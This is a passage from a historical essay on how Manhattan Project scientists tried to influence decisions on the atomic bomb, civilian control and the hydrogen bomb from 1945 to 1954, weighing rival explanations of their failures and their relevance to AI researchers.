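Compton nevertheless summarised the Franck Report and the first petition as outright opposition, and R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, summarised the final petition the same way. Anyone who read only these summaries would not have learned that the scientists were asking for steps he could take without giving up the bomb.

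Opinion at Oak Ridge was also divided. Eighteen scientists there endorsed Szilard's first petition but replaced its last paragraph with conditions that included "convincing warnings" of a new weapon and shared responsibility with the allies. At least 67 people, including Gest, signed a separate statement asking the government to describe and demonstrate the bomb before using it without restriction. Two others at Oak Ridge wrote a counter-petition, now in Szilard's papers at UC San Diego. They wanted to use the bomb at once if it could save "even a handful of American lives", and complained that Szilard had endangered the project's security.

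### From Chicago to a War Department file

Szilard's colleagues pressed him to send the petition through official channels, and he reluctantly agreed. On 19 July he gave Compton six unsigned copies and a signed one in a sealed envelope. He wanted only the people who handled the President's mail to open the envelope, so that the Army would not learn the signers' names.

On 24 July, Compton wrote about the petitions to Nichols, who ran the Manhattan District under Groves. Nichols sent the papers to Groves by military police courier on the 25th, the day the attack order went out. Groves held them for about a week before his office delivered them to Stimson's office on 1 August. Decades later, Gest examined the envelope at the National Archives and found that someone had torn it open roughly.

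Later accounts disagree about whether the papers went to the White House. Compton and Farrington Daniels, who directed the Met Lab's Chicago laboratory, wrote in 1948 that they had. Arneson's memorandum of May 1946 records a decision not to send them because doing so would serve "no useful purpose". It gives three reasons: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to speak through the Scientific Panel, and the President was abroad. The Nuclear Museum adds that officials had created the Panel partly to calm discontent among the scientists. Several writers, including Gest, also say that Stimson was still in Europe on 1 August, but Gest notes as well that he had returned on 30 July, and Kirstein agrees that he was back.

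Truman was away until 7 August, but that was a poor reason for not telling him, because Washington could have sent him a short petition in time. The State Department's *Use of atomic weapons in the war against Japan* lists messages about the bomb that Harrison and Groves sent to Stimson at Potsdam on 16, 17, 18 and 21 July. Groves told Freed in a 1963 interview that Stimson had arranged a direct line for him that avoided the normal staff channels.

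Nichols had advised Groves to forward the petition and the other papers to the President "with the proper comments", because this would help keep scientists with political ideas within official channels. He also thought that the papers, taken together, supported the existing plans. Nichols evidently did not expect the petition to change Truman's mind, but this was never tested because Groves and Stimson's office did not pass it on to him.

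### Groves's measures against the dissenters

On 4 July, the date on Szilard's covering letter, Groves wrote to Churchill's scientific adviser, Frederick Lindemann, Lord Cherwell, to ask what Cherwell and Szilard had discussed in Washington in May 1943. In *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945* (Groves and Lindemann 1945), Groves explains that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security". Proof that Szilard had given away secrets could have supported a charge under the Espionage Act.

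Cherwell replied on 12 July that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had refused to discuss a point from their earlier work at Oxford, saying he now worked for the American government. The petition may not have prompted Groves's letter, since Groves did not mention it and had suspected Szilard since 1942. But he was looking for evidence against Szilard, the leading dissenter, just as the petition began to circulate. The FBI was already following Szilard, according to *On July 4, 1945* (Mitchell 2025).

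The Army also applied its secrecy rules to the petition. Officers at Oak Ridge stopped people from circulating it because it implied that the project had a usable bomb. After Hiroshima, Szilard got the Manhattan District's approval to treat the text as unclassified and offered it to *Science*. In late August the District told him to make it secret again. Szilard complained to the University of Chicago's chancellor that the Army's definition of "secret" covered anything that might injure the prestige of a government activity. He recalled an officer's guess that Groves did not want readers to think there had been dissension in the project. The government did not declassify the petition until 1958.

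The inked-out lines in the Franck Report are weaker evidence of suppression during the war. Wellerstein (2012), in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, found that the Manhattan Project ordered the lines inked out in February 1946, after Rabinowitch had asked to publish the report. Anyone who opened it in June 1945 could have read all of it. The website that hosts a transcript instead attributes the inking to officials' outrage at the report.

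Some of the cuts concerned thorium, a possible bomb material, but others were purely political. Wellerstein managed to read the most heavily deleted sentence. In it, the committee feared that early unannounced use of the bomb might lead other nations to see the United States as "a nascent Germany", though Wellerstein is not quite sure of the word "nascent".

Accounts differ on whether people lost their jobs for signing the petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History states that few signers could continue in weapons work after the war, some because they could not get clearance and others because they objected to the work. The Army kept track of the signers in two lists, probably from late 1945 and late 1946, which mark each person as "Important" or "Not Important" and often give the date when the person left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the petition with the signers'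 job titles, infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, but Kirstein studied the same lists and found no evidence of a purge.

The claim that the Army dismissed many people for signing the petition remains unproven, though some may have lost clearances later. The dates when signers left are weak evidence of dismissal because, according to a note in Szilard's papers, most had come to Chicago temporarily from universities and laboratories elsewhere, so many would have left at the end of the war anyway.

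### Oppenheimer and the petition at Los Alamos

A petition from Los Alamos would have been harder to dismiss than one from Chicago, because the project still needed the scientists at Los Alamos. Szilard sent a copy of his petition to Teller, who did not circulate it. Years later, Teller told an interviewer that Oppenheimer had talked him out of it by saying that scientists had no business meddling in politics because they knew too little about it. The journalist Peter Wyden wrote that Oppenheimer had forbidden the petition, but Gest concludes that he only dissuaded Teller.

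Even that may overstate Oppenheimer's part. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (Teller 1945), the July letter declining to join the petition, Teller gave his own reasons and added that no amount of protest would save the scientists' souls. The historian Martin Sherwin, whom Gest cites, sees evidence that Teller never disagreed with Oppenheimer on the matter. The two had fallen out long before Teller blamed Oppenheimer.

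If Teller remembered the advice correctly, Oppenheimer did not follow it himself, since he had just written the Scientific Panel's recommendation in favour of military use. In practice he was objecting to political advice from scientists when the government had not asked for it.

Word of the petition reached some people at Los Alamos. Lilli Hornig, a chemist there, thought it was a good idea but believed the military had made its decision long before. Nobody knows how many of her colleagues would have signed the petition.

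### The July poll

Compton also asked Daniels to poll the Chicago scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) reports 150 secret votes. JF Ptak Science Books (2008) gives the total number of scientists as about 250. The published transcript dates the vote to Thursday 18 July, but the 18th was a Wednesday. JF Ptak Science Books places the poll before the test in New Mexico, so the vote was probably on Thursday 12 July.

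| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective in ending the war at least cost to American forces | 23 | 15% |
| Give a "military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
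| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but do not use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was also the vaguest. It could have meant a bomb on a remote army base, or a bomb on a city with further bombs held back. In his memoirs, Nichols correctly added the first two rows and reported that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. In 1960, *U.S. News & World Report* added the second and third rows, also correctly, and reported that 72% wanted a demonstration and another chance to surrender.

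Only 15% chose to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily, the option closest to what the government did. Even fewer, 13%, wanted to rule out military use. A large majority were prepared to see the bomb used if Japan did not surrender first, even in the laboratory where most of the dissent arose.

### Why the dissent came late, and from Chicago

Franck and colleagues gave fear of a German bomb as their main reason for starting the work. While scientists still had that fear, anyone who slowed the project down might have been helping Hitler. They felt free to object only after Germany's defeat removed the danger in May 1945. By then the bomb was nearly finished, and the project had little further need for many of them.

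Groves told Freed that the objectors were bitterly anti-German and did not seem to feel the same way about Japan. That may have been true of some, but their argument did not depend on it. They had supported building the bomb because an enemy might use one on the United States, and they did not think Japan could.

Groves also said that the Chicago group was "not too much occupied" by then. He had kept it together in case something went wrong at Hanford, and recalled one occasion when it was very important to have the group available.

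The Met Lab's scientists therefore had time to think about the bomb's consequences, but the project no longer needed much from them. If they had all stopped work in June 1945, the August attacks would almost certainly have gone ahead, because Hanford was already producing plutonium and Los Alamos was preparing the weapons. Stopping would have mattered only if the reactors had failed again. Neither the Franck committee nor the petitioners threatened to stop work.

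Twenty of the final petition's 70 signers were junior chemists, junior physicists or research assistants, and several others worked in biology or health. Wigner signed, as did Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the laboratory. But of the Franck committee's seven members, only Szilard and J. J. Nickson, a medical doctor, signed.

### If Truman had read them

In mid-June, Truman still had plenty of time to change the plans. The test was a month away and nobody had written an attack order. The Franck Report would have told him plainly that the bomb meant "wholesale destruction of civilian life", which he may not have understood until August. He might then have insisted on a more military target or an explicit warning, both of which Marshall had recently suggested.

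More probably, Truman would have passed the report to Stimson, whose committee and scientific advisers had already given their answer. A demonstration was even less likely. Truman later told his aide Clark Clifford that he had considered one and decided that it would not be enough after such a terrible war. This recollection dates from long afterwards, but the Franck Report would have given him little reason to think otherwise, since it did not argue that a demonstration would end the war. Kirstein thinks Truman may have seen a letter against the bomb from O. C. Brewster, an engineer on the project, but if he did, it had no visible effect.

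By late July, less could still be changed. If someone had cabled the petition to Potsdam on 19 July, Truman would have had it before the attack order and before the Allies published their surrender terms, and he might have made the terms more detailed. But he turned down Stimson's proposal to reassure the Japanese about their Emperor, and 70 scientists he had never met were unlikely to be more persuasive. Gest says he had hoped only to influence the choice of targets, and he agrees with Bernstein that the momentum was too great by then.

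After 26 July Truman could have replied that he had already done most of what the petitioners asked, because the Allies had published surrender terms and Japan had not accepted them. The terms did not mention an atomic bomb, but the petition had not asked for a warning that mentioned one.

Szilard's first petition might have worked better than the final one, because it referred directly to destroying Japanese cities, the point most likely to be new to Truman. Szilard removed that wording to win more signatures. The final version referred only to "attacks by atomic bombs" on Japan, and mentioned cities only as places that would be in danger after the war.

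## August 1945 to 1954: what scientists could do once the secret was out

In October 1945 Szilard and other scientists from the project were back in Washington, fighting a bill on who would control atomic energy in peacetime. Several of the obstacles they had faced in July were gone. Within days of Nagasaki the government had released Smyth's official account of the project, with Truman's personal approval. *The Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2017) explains that Bush and Conant wanted the public to have the basic facts it needed to make decisions about atomic energy. Groves wanted a clear boundary between what could be discussed and what was still secret. People who had worked on the bomb could now discuss anything in the report, but risked prosecution under the Espionage Act if they went beyond it.

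Groves still decided what the scientists could disclose, but they needed little secret information to make a political argument about the bomb. They could also take that argument to Congress and the newspapers without going through his office, and Congress had not yet voted.

### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

The War Department had its legislation ready first. Kenneth Royall, an Army general, and the lawyer William Marbury had drafted it with the Interim Committee. Known as the May-Johnson bill after its sponsors, Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson, it proposed a commission with sweeping powers over atomic materials, plants and information. Under some circumstances, the President could appoint military officers as the commission's two full-time administrators. According to Gosling, the penalty for breaking the bill's security rules would have been ten years in prison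 and a $100,000 fine, although the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* puts the prison term at five years.

On 3 October Truman urged Congress to act quickly. May held a single day of hearings on the 9th, and Groves and Bush spoke for the bill. Szilard, Harold Urey and Edward Condon, the physicist who had left Los Alamos over compartmentalization, called the one-day limit a "shocking abuse of legislative discretion". The Chicago and Oak Ridge scientists, who had just spent three years working under similar security rules, complained that the new commission would be "virtually immune from outside criticism or review" because its own rules could hide whatever it did.

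Scientists quickly formed associations at the main sites, and in November these joined to form the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists. According to *Nuclear Protest Movements*, it had a small Washington office with one secretary and, at its height, about 3,000 members. Members lobbied congressmen, testified and talked to reporters. The Chicago group recruited Edward Levi, a law professor, to argue against the bill. TIME's *The Guilty Men* reported that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown, and that the House committee, flooded with protests, had begun overhauling the bill. May agreed to a second day of hearings on 18 October, and Szilard testified.

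The scientists also found allies outside physics, including the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of trade unions. A Hollywood political group arranged for scientists to speak at small meetings, as WCFTR's *Fighting for Civilian Control of Atomic Power* describes. In the House, Helen Gahagan Douglas of California argued that Americans had to know more before their representatives acted. In the Senate, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan delayed the bill with a parliamentary manoeuvre.

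Some scientists also hinted that they might refuse to work for the government, which almost none had done during the war. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Atomic Energy Commission* (2016) quotes Fermi as saying that "we cannot work for the government" unless research was free. Physicists could now return to their universities, and the government needed some of them to stay if it wanted to keep its lead. But nobody organised a refusal, and Fermi himself considered the May-Johnson bill acceptable.

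So did Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Oppenheimer. Three of the four members of the wartime Scientific Panel therefore disagreed with most of their colleagues. In the summer of 1945 officials had cited the Panel as representing scientists' views and ignored other scientists, but in October those others could speak to Congress themselves, so a few eminent scientists could no longer settle the matter for everyone.

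### What Truman wanted

The campaign does not explain the result on its own. John Snyder, one of Truman's senior officials, gave him a critical analysis of the bill, and Truman withdrew his support. Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut led a special committee, advised by Condon, that spent most of November and December learning about atomic physics. On 20 December McMahon introduced a substitute bill. Truman told him in a letter of 1 February (Truman Library, 1946) that the commission should be "composed exclusively of civilians". At a press conference in March (transcript also at the Truman Library), he called it a mistake to believe "that only the military can guard the national security".

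In Wellerstein's account, as Ross summarises it, the bombings left Truman determined to keep the weapon under his own authority, because he hoped this would prevent it from being used again. If so, the scientists were pressing a President who was already inclined to agree with them.

But Truman had backed the May-Johnson bill in October, two months after Nagasaki, so his dislike of the bomb had not been enough to make him see the bill's faults. In his February letter he credited the Senate hearings with giving him "additional technical information and expressions of public opinion". The scientists probably helped most by delaying the bill. If Representative May's single day of hearings had been the last, Congress might well have passed it before Truman reconsidered.

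Groves still objected to leaving atomic weapons in civilian custody, and he persuaded Vandenberg to propose a military board alongside the commission. The board became the Military Liaison Committee, which could make recommendations but had no final authority. The Senate passed McMahon's bill on 1 June 1946. TIME reported that the House wanted one military representative on the commission itself, but backed down when senators led by Vandenberg refused. Vandenberg was a useful ally to the scientists, but they hardly controlled him. He had stalled the Army's bill and kept officers off the commission, but he had also helped the Army amend the replacement bill.

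Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, and on 1 January 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the Army's laboratories, plants and weapons. The scientists did not get everything they wanted. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that late changes added harsh punishments for revealing atomic secrets. The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control* reported that one critic, Furry, thought the Act gave only the "appearance of civilian control". He complained that the commission had to share all its information with the liaison board, while the board could keep its own files closed.

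Furry was too pessimistic about the next few years, since the commission kept almost the entire stockpile while Truman was President. From Eisenhower's time on, the military held nearly all of it. More importantly, the Act has no rules on using the weapons, and it lets the President order the commission to deliver them to the armed forces. So the scientists' greatest political success gave them no more say over dropping an atomic bomb than they had in July 1945.

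### International control fails

The Franck committee had cared most about an international agreement, and for a few months in 1946 the government seemed to agree. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed an international authority to control the world's fissile material. The five men were consultants to the State Department, and the Secretary of State acknowledged in his foreword that the report was mainly their work. Oppenheimer, who had only advised the Interim Committee in 1945, now helped draft policy.

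Truman then appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the United States in the negotiations, a choice Ross lists among Truman's missteps. Baruch presented a revised plan at the United Nations on 14 June. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about inspections and about whether the Americans should give up their bombs first. Many American officials were also unwilling to hand over atomic secrets, especially after the discovery of Soviet spies. By January 1947 Soviet opposition had made the plan useless.

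Melillo (2023), in *How Einstein, Oppenheimer and Other Scientists Failed to Convince Americans*, puts much of the blame on the scientists. When Oppenheimer met Truman on 25 October 1945, Truman told him the Soviets would never build a bomb. Oppenheimer was so taken aback that he said he felt he had blood on his hands instead of making his case. Truman later called him a "cry-baby scientist". The Federation turned to the public and asked the advertising industry for help. It had many people to persuade. In a poll that October, only 17% of Americans wanted to put the making of atomic bombs under the UN Security Council, and 85% approved of the bombing of Japan.

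Radio spots began in late summer 1946, on programmes such as Bob Hope's. They frightened listeners and told them to inform themselves, but did not tell them what to do next. The scientists disagreed about whether to ask for control by the United Nations or for a world government, which Urey supported. They also could not raise enough money for a pamphlet to go with the broadcasts.

These weaknesses probably did not decide the outcome. Within months of his outburst, Oppenheimer was helping to write the State Department's plan, so it had not shut him out. The radio spots aired after Baruch had presented his version. A better campaign might have made the American terms more generous, but it could not have secured the Soviet government's consent. For domestic control, the scientists had needed to persuade only Congress and the President.

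### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

By 1949 some of the scientists had a formal role in government. Oppenheimer chaired the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, whose members included Conant, Fermi and Seaborg. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, the commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", or hydrogen bomb. The Super would use an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and adding more deuterium would make the explosion bigger, with no natural limit.

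Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October, while Seaborg was in Europe. The General Advisory Committee (1949) estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. No member endorsed that effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the bomb should never be produced and might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing", but wanted to make American restraint conditional on a pledge by other countries not to develop it. They thought existing methods could probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

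Unlike the Franck committee, the advisers dealt with the officials' main worry. They explained that the United States could do without the new weapon because, if the Soviets built and used one, it could strike back with comparable effect using its large stock of atomic bombs. They also recommended studying ways to make more fissile material and stepping up work on tactical atomic weapons, so nobody could reasonably dismiss their advice as the work of pacifists.

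The advice still failed. The commissioners wrote that the problem could not "be finally resolved within the Commission", according to the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, and it went to Truman. The committee had asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement, but the argument stayed largely secret, so the Federation could not campaign as it had against the May-Johnson bill. McMahon, who now chaired the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, pressed for the hydrogen bomb, as did Teller and Lawrence. Truman could therefore find distinguished physicists on either side.

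Cold War tensions had also risen. Communists had taken power in Czechoslovakia and China, and the Soviets had blockaded Berlin. In a July 1948 statement, before the Soviet test, Truman had already directed "every effort" towards keeping the American lead in atomic weapons (Truman Library, 1948). On 31 January 1950 he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead.

Herbert York, a physicist who had run a weapons laboratory, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. But Oppenheimer changed his position after Teller's 1951 work showed the bomb could be built. He thought the Soviets would inevitably make one, according to Milestone Documents' *General Advisory Committee Report on the Building of the H-Bomb*. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952.

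### What the advice cost Oppenheimer

In December 1953 the commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges covered his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his old Communist associations, many of which the Army had known about when Groves cleared him in 1943. A security board heard the case from 12 April to 6 May 1954. Oppenheimer had to account for the 1949 report. He read aloud from the statement by Fermi and Rabi, and remarked that the one he had signed was "not quite so ethical and fundamental". The board voted two to one against him, and in June the commission upheld the result four to one.

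Historians still argue about how much Oppenheimer's views on the hydrogen bomb contributed to the loss of his security clearance. The commission's majority based its decision on his character and associations, and denied that it was punishing him for an opinion. The Atlantic's *The Scientists Who Understood Their Obligation to Humanity* attributes his downfall partly to his views on the hydrogen bomb and the arms race. The security board had examined those views at length, and its majority called his conduct on the hydrogen bomb disturbing.

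The civilian commission that the scientists had fought for did this, under security provisions that Congress had added to the 1946 Act. Oppenheimer was also easier to replace than he had been in 1943, because others could now design the weapons. His remaining influence depended on seeing secret papers and talking to officials, and the government could end both by withdrawing his clearance. Other advisers could see the risk, though it is hard to show how many kept quiet because of it.

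### Which conditions went with success

The table sets the two post-war failures and the one success beside the attempt of 1945.

| | Use of the bomb, 1945 | Domestic control, 1945–46 | International control, 1946 | Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the matter public? | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly not |
| Was the decision still open? | Barely, after 1 June | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Were the scientists united? | No | Mostly, though several leaders accepted the Army's bill | On the aim, not the form | The committee was, physicists in general were not |
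| Did they have allies with votes? | One, Bard, on part of it | Yes, in both houses and then the President | Some in Washington, none in Moscow | A few, but not McMahon |
| Did the state want the opposite? | Yes | The Army did, Truman did not | The Soviet Union did | Largely, after the Soviet test |
| Result | Failed | Mostly won | Failed | Overruled |

The scientists lost two of the three cases in which the decision was still open, so an open decision was clearly not enough. Publicity was not enough either, since the talks on international control were public and failed. The successful campaign differed in having allies whose votes could settle the matter and a head of government who did not want the opposite outcome. Unity seems to have mattered less than one might expect, since the committee of 1949 was more united than the scientists of 1945–46 and still lost.

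This comparison deserves little weight. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, and the cases are not independent, because the same few dozen people appear in most of them and each result affected the next. Some entries are also easier to fill in with hindsight. Truman looks like an ally in 1946, but in early October 1945 he would have counted as an opponent, and the scientists' campaign helped change his position.

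The requests also differed in what the government would have to give up. Under civilian control it could still make as many bombs as it liked, whereas the other three requests would have meant forgoing an attack, a monopoly or a new weapon. That difference might explain the results as well as anything in the table. However, the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits scientists with an essential role in later limits on nuclear tests and missile defences, which did require governments to give something up.

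## 1947 to 2025: rival explanations and the comparison with AI

Each explanation of the scientists' failure in 1945 implies a different remedy. If officials never heard the objections, the scientists needed better access. If the government had in effect made up its mind years earlier, the scientists needed to object sooner. If the scientists were too divided, they needed to organise. But if officials wanted something else, none of this would have helped much, and the scientists needed another kind of leverage, such as refusal or a vote. Writers who apply the case to AI tend to rely on one explanation, so the explanations need testing first.

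### Blocked channels

Many of the scientists blamed the Army's control over their messages. They argued that they had something important to tell the President, that the authorised routes to him ran through Groves, and that he might have acted differently if he had heard it. Knebel and Bailey made the same charge in *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* in 1963, after *Look* magazine had spent two years getting the project's secret files cleared. They wrote that Truman was "denied access" to the petitions.

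Secrecy also isolated the scientists from one another. John Simpson, a young physicist at the Met Lab, later recalled that he hadn't known what Franck and Szilard were doing, according to the CERN Courier. Some of the secrecy was voluntary. After Churchill rebuffed Bohr in 1944, Einstein suggested that the two of them alert leading scientists in other countries, but Bohr thought they should follow the security rules.

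If blocked channels were the main cause, objections that did get through should have had some effect. The advice to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before the attack did have an effect. Bernstein shows that the Interim Committee decided against this in May 1945, but Bush and Conant kept arguing for it with the Scientific Panel's support. The committee reversed its decision on 21 June, and Stimson changed his mind too.

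Access was much less useful to people who wanted to change the attack itself. On 18 June, at a White House meeting with Truman and the military chiefs, Assistant Secretary of War John McCloy proposed telling Japan's Emperor that the United States had the bomb and would use it unless Japan surrendered. The others answered that nobody could be sure the bomb would work. Bernstein's sources for this exchange all date from after the war, but if they are right, a senior official proposed an explicit warning to Truman a month before Szilard finished his petition. The test of 16 July largely removed the objection to McCloy's proposal, but the Potsdam Declaration did not mention the bomb.

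Poor communication channels had also obstructed advice that the government later accepted. *Leo Szilard's Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class* (2021), an essay by Zachary Lerangis in Palladium, describes how a scientist in England urged Conant in 1941 to speed up work on fission, and Conant cut the scientist short because the complaint was "out of channels". Bush told Lawrence that he could either work through the official machinery or be "utterly on the outside". Within a year Roosevelt had approved the programme that Lawrence wanted. Obstruction only delayed that advice, so something else must explain why the objections of 1945 did worse.

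### A decision already made

Groves thought there had been no real decision for the scientists to influence. Knebel and Bailey report that he compared Truman to "a little boy on a toboggan". In Groves's view, Truman could have refused, but nobody ever asked for his approval. Knebel and Bailey found nothing in the project's files to show that Truman had ever made an affirmative decision, and Wellerstein titled an August 2025 article "Truman Never Ordered the Use of the Atomic Bombs".

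Bernstein puts more weight on the assumption Truman inherited, that the bomb would be used, and thinks Truman had neither the confidence nor the incentive to question it. The objectors were therefore arguing about whether to use the bomb when hardly anyone in Washington was considering that question. When Stimson invited people to join the Interim Committee, he did not list it among the committee's tasks. The operation also did not go through the usual military review. In his memoir, excerpted by Isegoria, Groves says the Joint Chiefs of Staff never formally considered the operation, partly because of secrecy and partly because Admiral William Leahy, the President's chief of staff, did not believe in the weapon.

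If this account is right, someone who joined late and had no stake in earlier decisions should have found it easiest to object. Ralph Bard, the only member of the Interim Committee who came to favour an explicit warning, fits that prediction. Bernstein notes that Bard was also the only member, with one possible exception, who had not known about the bomb before his appointment. This is only one example, so it supports the account weakly.

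Roosevelt's doubts count against the idea that the question was closed from the start. In September 1944 he agreed with Churchill that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". Three days later he asked Bush whether to use it on Japan or only to test it in the United States and threaten Japan with it. Bush replied that the question could wait, and Roosevelt agreed. Bernstein considers these doubts fleeting, since there is no reliable evidence that Roosevelt raised them again. Even so, Bush, one of the best-placed scientific administrators in the country, had postponed the Met Lab's question when the President put it to him ten months before the petition.

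Plans could also change late, as when Stimson removed Kyoto from the target list and when Truman stopped the bombing on 10 August. Groves was inconsistent about Truman's part, describing it as noninterference but praising, in the same passage, Truman's "unsurpassed courage" in personally determining the course of the operation. Use of the bomb is better described as a strong default. It would happen unless someone with authority stopped it, and that person would have to give a reason.

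### Disagreement among the scientists

When experts disagree, officials can choose the ones who support them. In 1945 officials had the Scientific Panel's endorsement of military use, and they could have cited Teller or the counter-petition from Oak Ridge. Lerangis adds that Szilard was a poor organiser who could get colleagues to sign petitions but had no strong backing when it mattered.

If division among the scientists had been the main cause of their lack of influence in 1945, united scientists should have done better than divided ones. The advisory committee of 1949 was united against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, and Truman overruled it. Scientists were divided over the May-Johnson bill, which Oppenheimer, Lawrence and Fermi had accepted, yet those who fought it won.

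Unity may not help much, because a government needs only one credible expert on its side. *Science's Uncertain Authority in Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, gives a later example. From April 2001 the CIA reported an analyst's view that aluminium tubes sought by Iraq were probably for a nuclear weapons programme. Scientists at the Department of Energy, probably the world's leading experts on such matters, challenged this at once, and State Department analysts later did the same. The administration still used the CIA's version in its case for war, even though the dissenting scientists worked for the government and the question was a technical one within their field. Those scientists had most of the advantages that the Met Lab lacked.

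The way officials consulted scientists may also have caused some of the division. Bernstein suggests that the Scientific Panel's members were wary of proposing a change of tactics because they might take the blame if it failed, especially if Americans died. The petitioners did not have that worry, since nobody had asked them for a recommendation.

### Advice the government did not want

The remaining explanation is that officials follow advice when it serves their aims. Truman wanted to end the war quickly with as few American deaths as possible, and holding back the bomb seemed to put both at risk. Bernstein identifies a secondary aim of making the Soviet Union easier to deal with after the war. He thinks this aim discouraged officials from looking for alternatives to the bomb, but was not why the United States used it. He also thinks they would probably have reconsidered if they had expected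 the bombing to harm their plans for the peace.

The Franck committee had made this argument, but officials disagreed about how soon an arms race would come. Bush and Conant, both scientific administrators, told the Interim Committee that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in about four years, whereas Groves said about twenty. Byrnes, the President's representative, accepted Groves's estimate. The Soviet test came in four years. Bush and Conant had taken part in the discussion and were right on this point, but they failed to persuade Byrnes.

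Officials also trusted scientists' technical work but not their political judgement. Windows on Theory's *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"* (2023) points out that the government committed itself to the project mainly on the basis of paper calculations, while spying on the scientists who had made them. After Szilard visited him in May 1945, Byrnes complained of Szilard's "desire to participate in policymaking". Szilard had proposed that a group of scientists advise the Cabinet directly, and Byrnes saw this as a reason to trust him less.

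If this explanation is right, the same people will succeed when their advice is welcome and fail when it is not. That fits the lobbying of 1939–41 and the defeat over the hydrogen bomb. But the explanation is easy to abuse, because one can always infer what a government wanted from what it did. It also assumes that the government had a single, fixed set of aims. In May 1945 Marshall wanted to begin with a military target, and Stimson wanted to spare civilians as far as possible. Truman backed the May-Johnson bill before he turned against it.

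The explanation that officials did not want the advice still accounts for more of the cases than any other. In 1945 the strong default was to use the bomb, which made the decision even harder to change, because an official with doubts had to turn them into a definite proposal. Stimson did this only for Kyoto. The people most eager to write such proposals were in Chicago, out of touch with the officials who might have used them.

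### Must one be the decision-maker?

*The Scientists, the Statesmen, and the Bomb*, a 2021 report by the analysts Samo Burja and Lerangis, draws a stronger lesson for AI than any other account. It concludes that the only reliable way to affect a decision is to be the person who makes it. Bohr and Szilard had standing, expert knowledge, good arguments and access to powerful people, and officials still ignored them.

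Bush doesn't fit this conclusion well. In 1940 he wanted a new organisation for weapons research that would answer directly to the President. By Lerangis's own account, he won over people in the military, Congress and the administration, above all Roosevelt's close adviser Harry Hopkins, and then got Roosevelt's approval in less than ten minutes. Bush later agreed with critics who had called this an "end run" around established channels. He was not the decision-maker, but he knew how Washington worked and had an organised group behind him. He also asked for something Roosevelt was glad to give, and generally left policy to the generals and statesmen. Burja and Lerangis could reply that this influence was unreliable, since Roosevelt left Bush out of the atomic talks with Churchill in 1944.

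Szilard, too, had some success without holding any office. According to The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, the government had still not delivered the money it had promised for chain-reaction experiments by the spring of 1940. Szilard drafted a letter for Einstein warning the White House that Szilard would publish a paper on how a chain reaction in uranium could work unless the money came, and it arrived soon afterwards. Ord describes two more cases. Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, which probably left the German programme dependent on heavy water that was vulnerable to attack. In May 1940 he got the physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper on how to make what became known as plutonium.

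In each of these cases a scientist controlled something that others needed, namely whether a result appeared in print. This was a narrower power than making the decision itself. By 1945 the Army controlled publication, and the objectors could withhold only their labour, which the Army no longer much needed.

Langosco (2022), in *Linkpost*, accepts only a weaker version of the claim, which is that people who want influence need a good model of the institutions they work in and a concrete idea of how they will affect a decision. He argues that AI researchers' worries about catastrophic risks will have little effect if the researchers are not in a position to decide, for example, whether to put another hundred times more computing power into a model that seems safe. The weaker version is easier to defend, but it gives less reason to expect that understanding institutions will bring influence.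 Bard presumably understood the wartime government far better than Szilard did, and he did not change the plan either.

A reader of Langosco's post, who signs as Ramiro, argues instead that Bohr and Szilard failed because the task was very hard and because officials regarded them as experts on building the bomb but not on using it. He does not think they were naive or powerless. He contrasts them with the scientists behind the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on limits for gene-splicing experiments, and the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. He thinks those scientists had no more influence than Bohr and Szilard, but their conclusions fitted officials' interests a little better.

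Langosco agreed, and quoted Zaidi and Dafoe's similar judgement in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have brought international control of atomic energy in 1945–46.

Ramiro does not show what officials wanted in either of his cases, so they illustrate his argument more than they test it. Asilomar also differed because the biologists were limiting their own experiments, so they could begin without anyone's permission. That makes Asilomar a better example of scientists controlling their own work than of scientists persuading others.

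### Commissioned advice and imagined races

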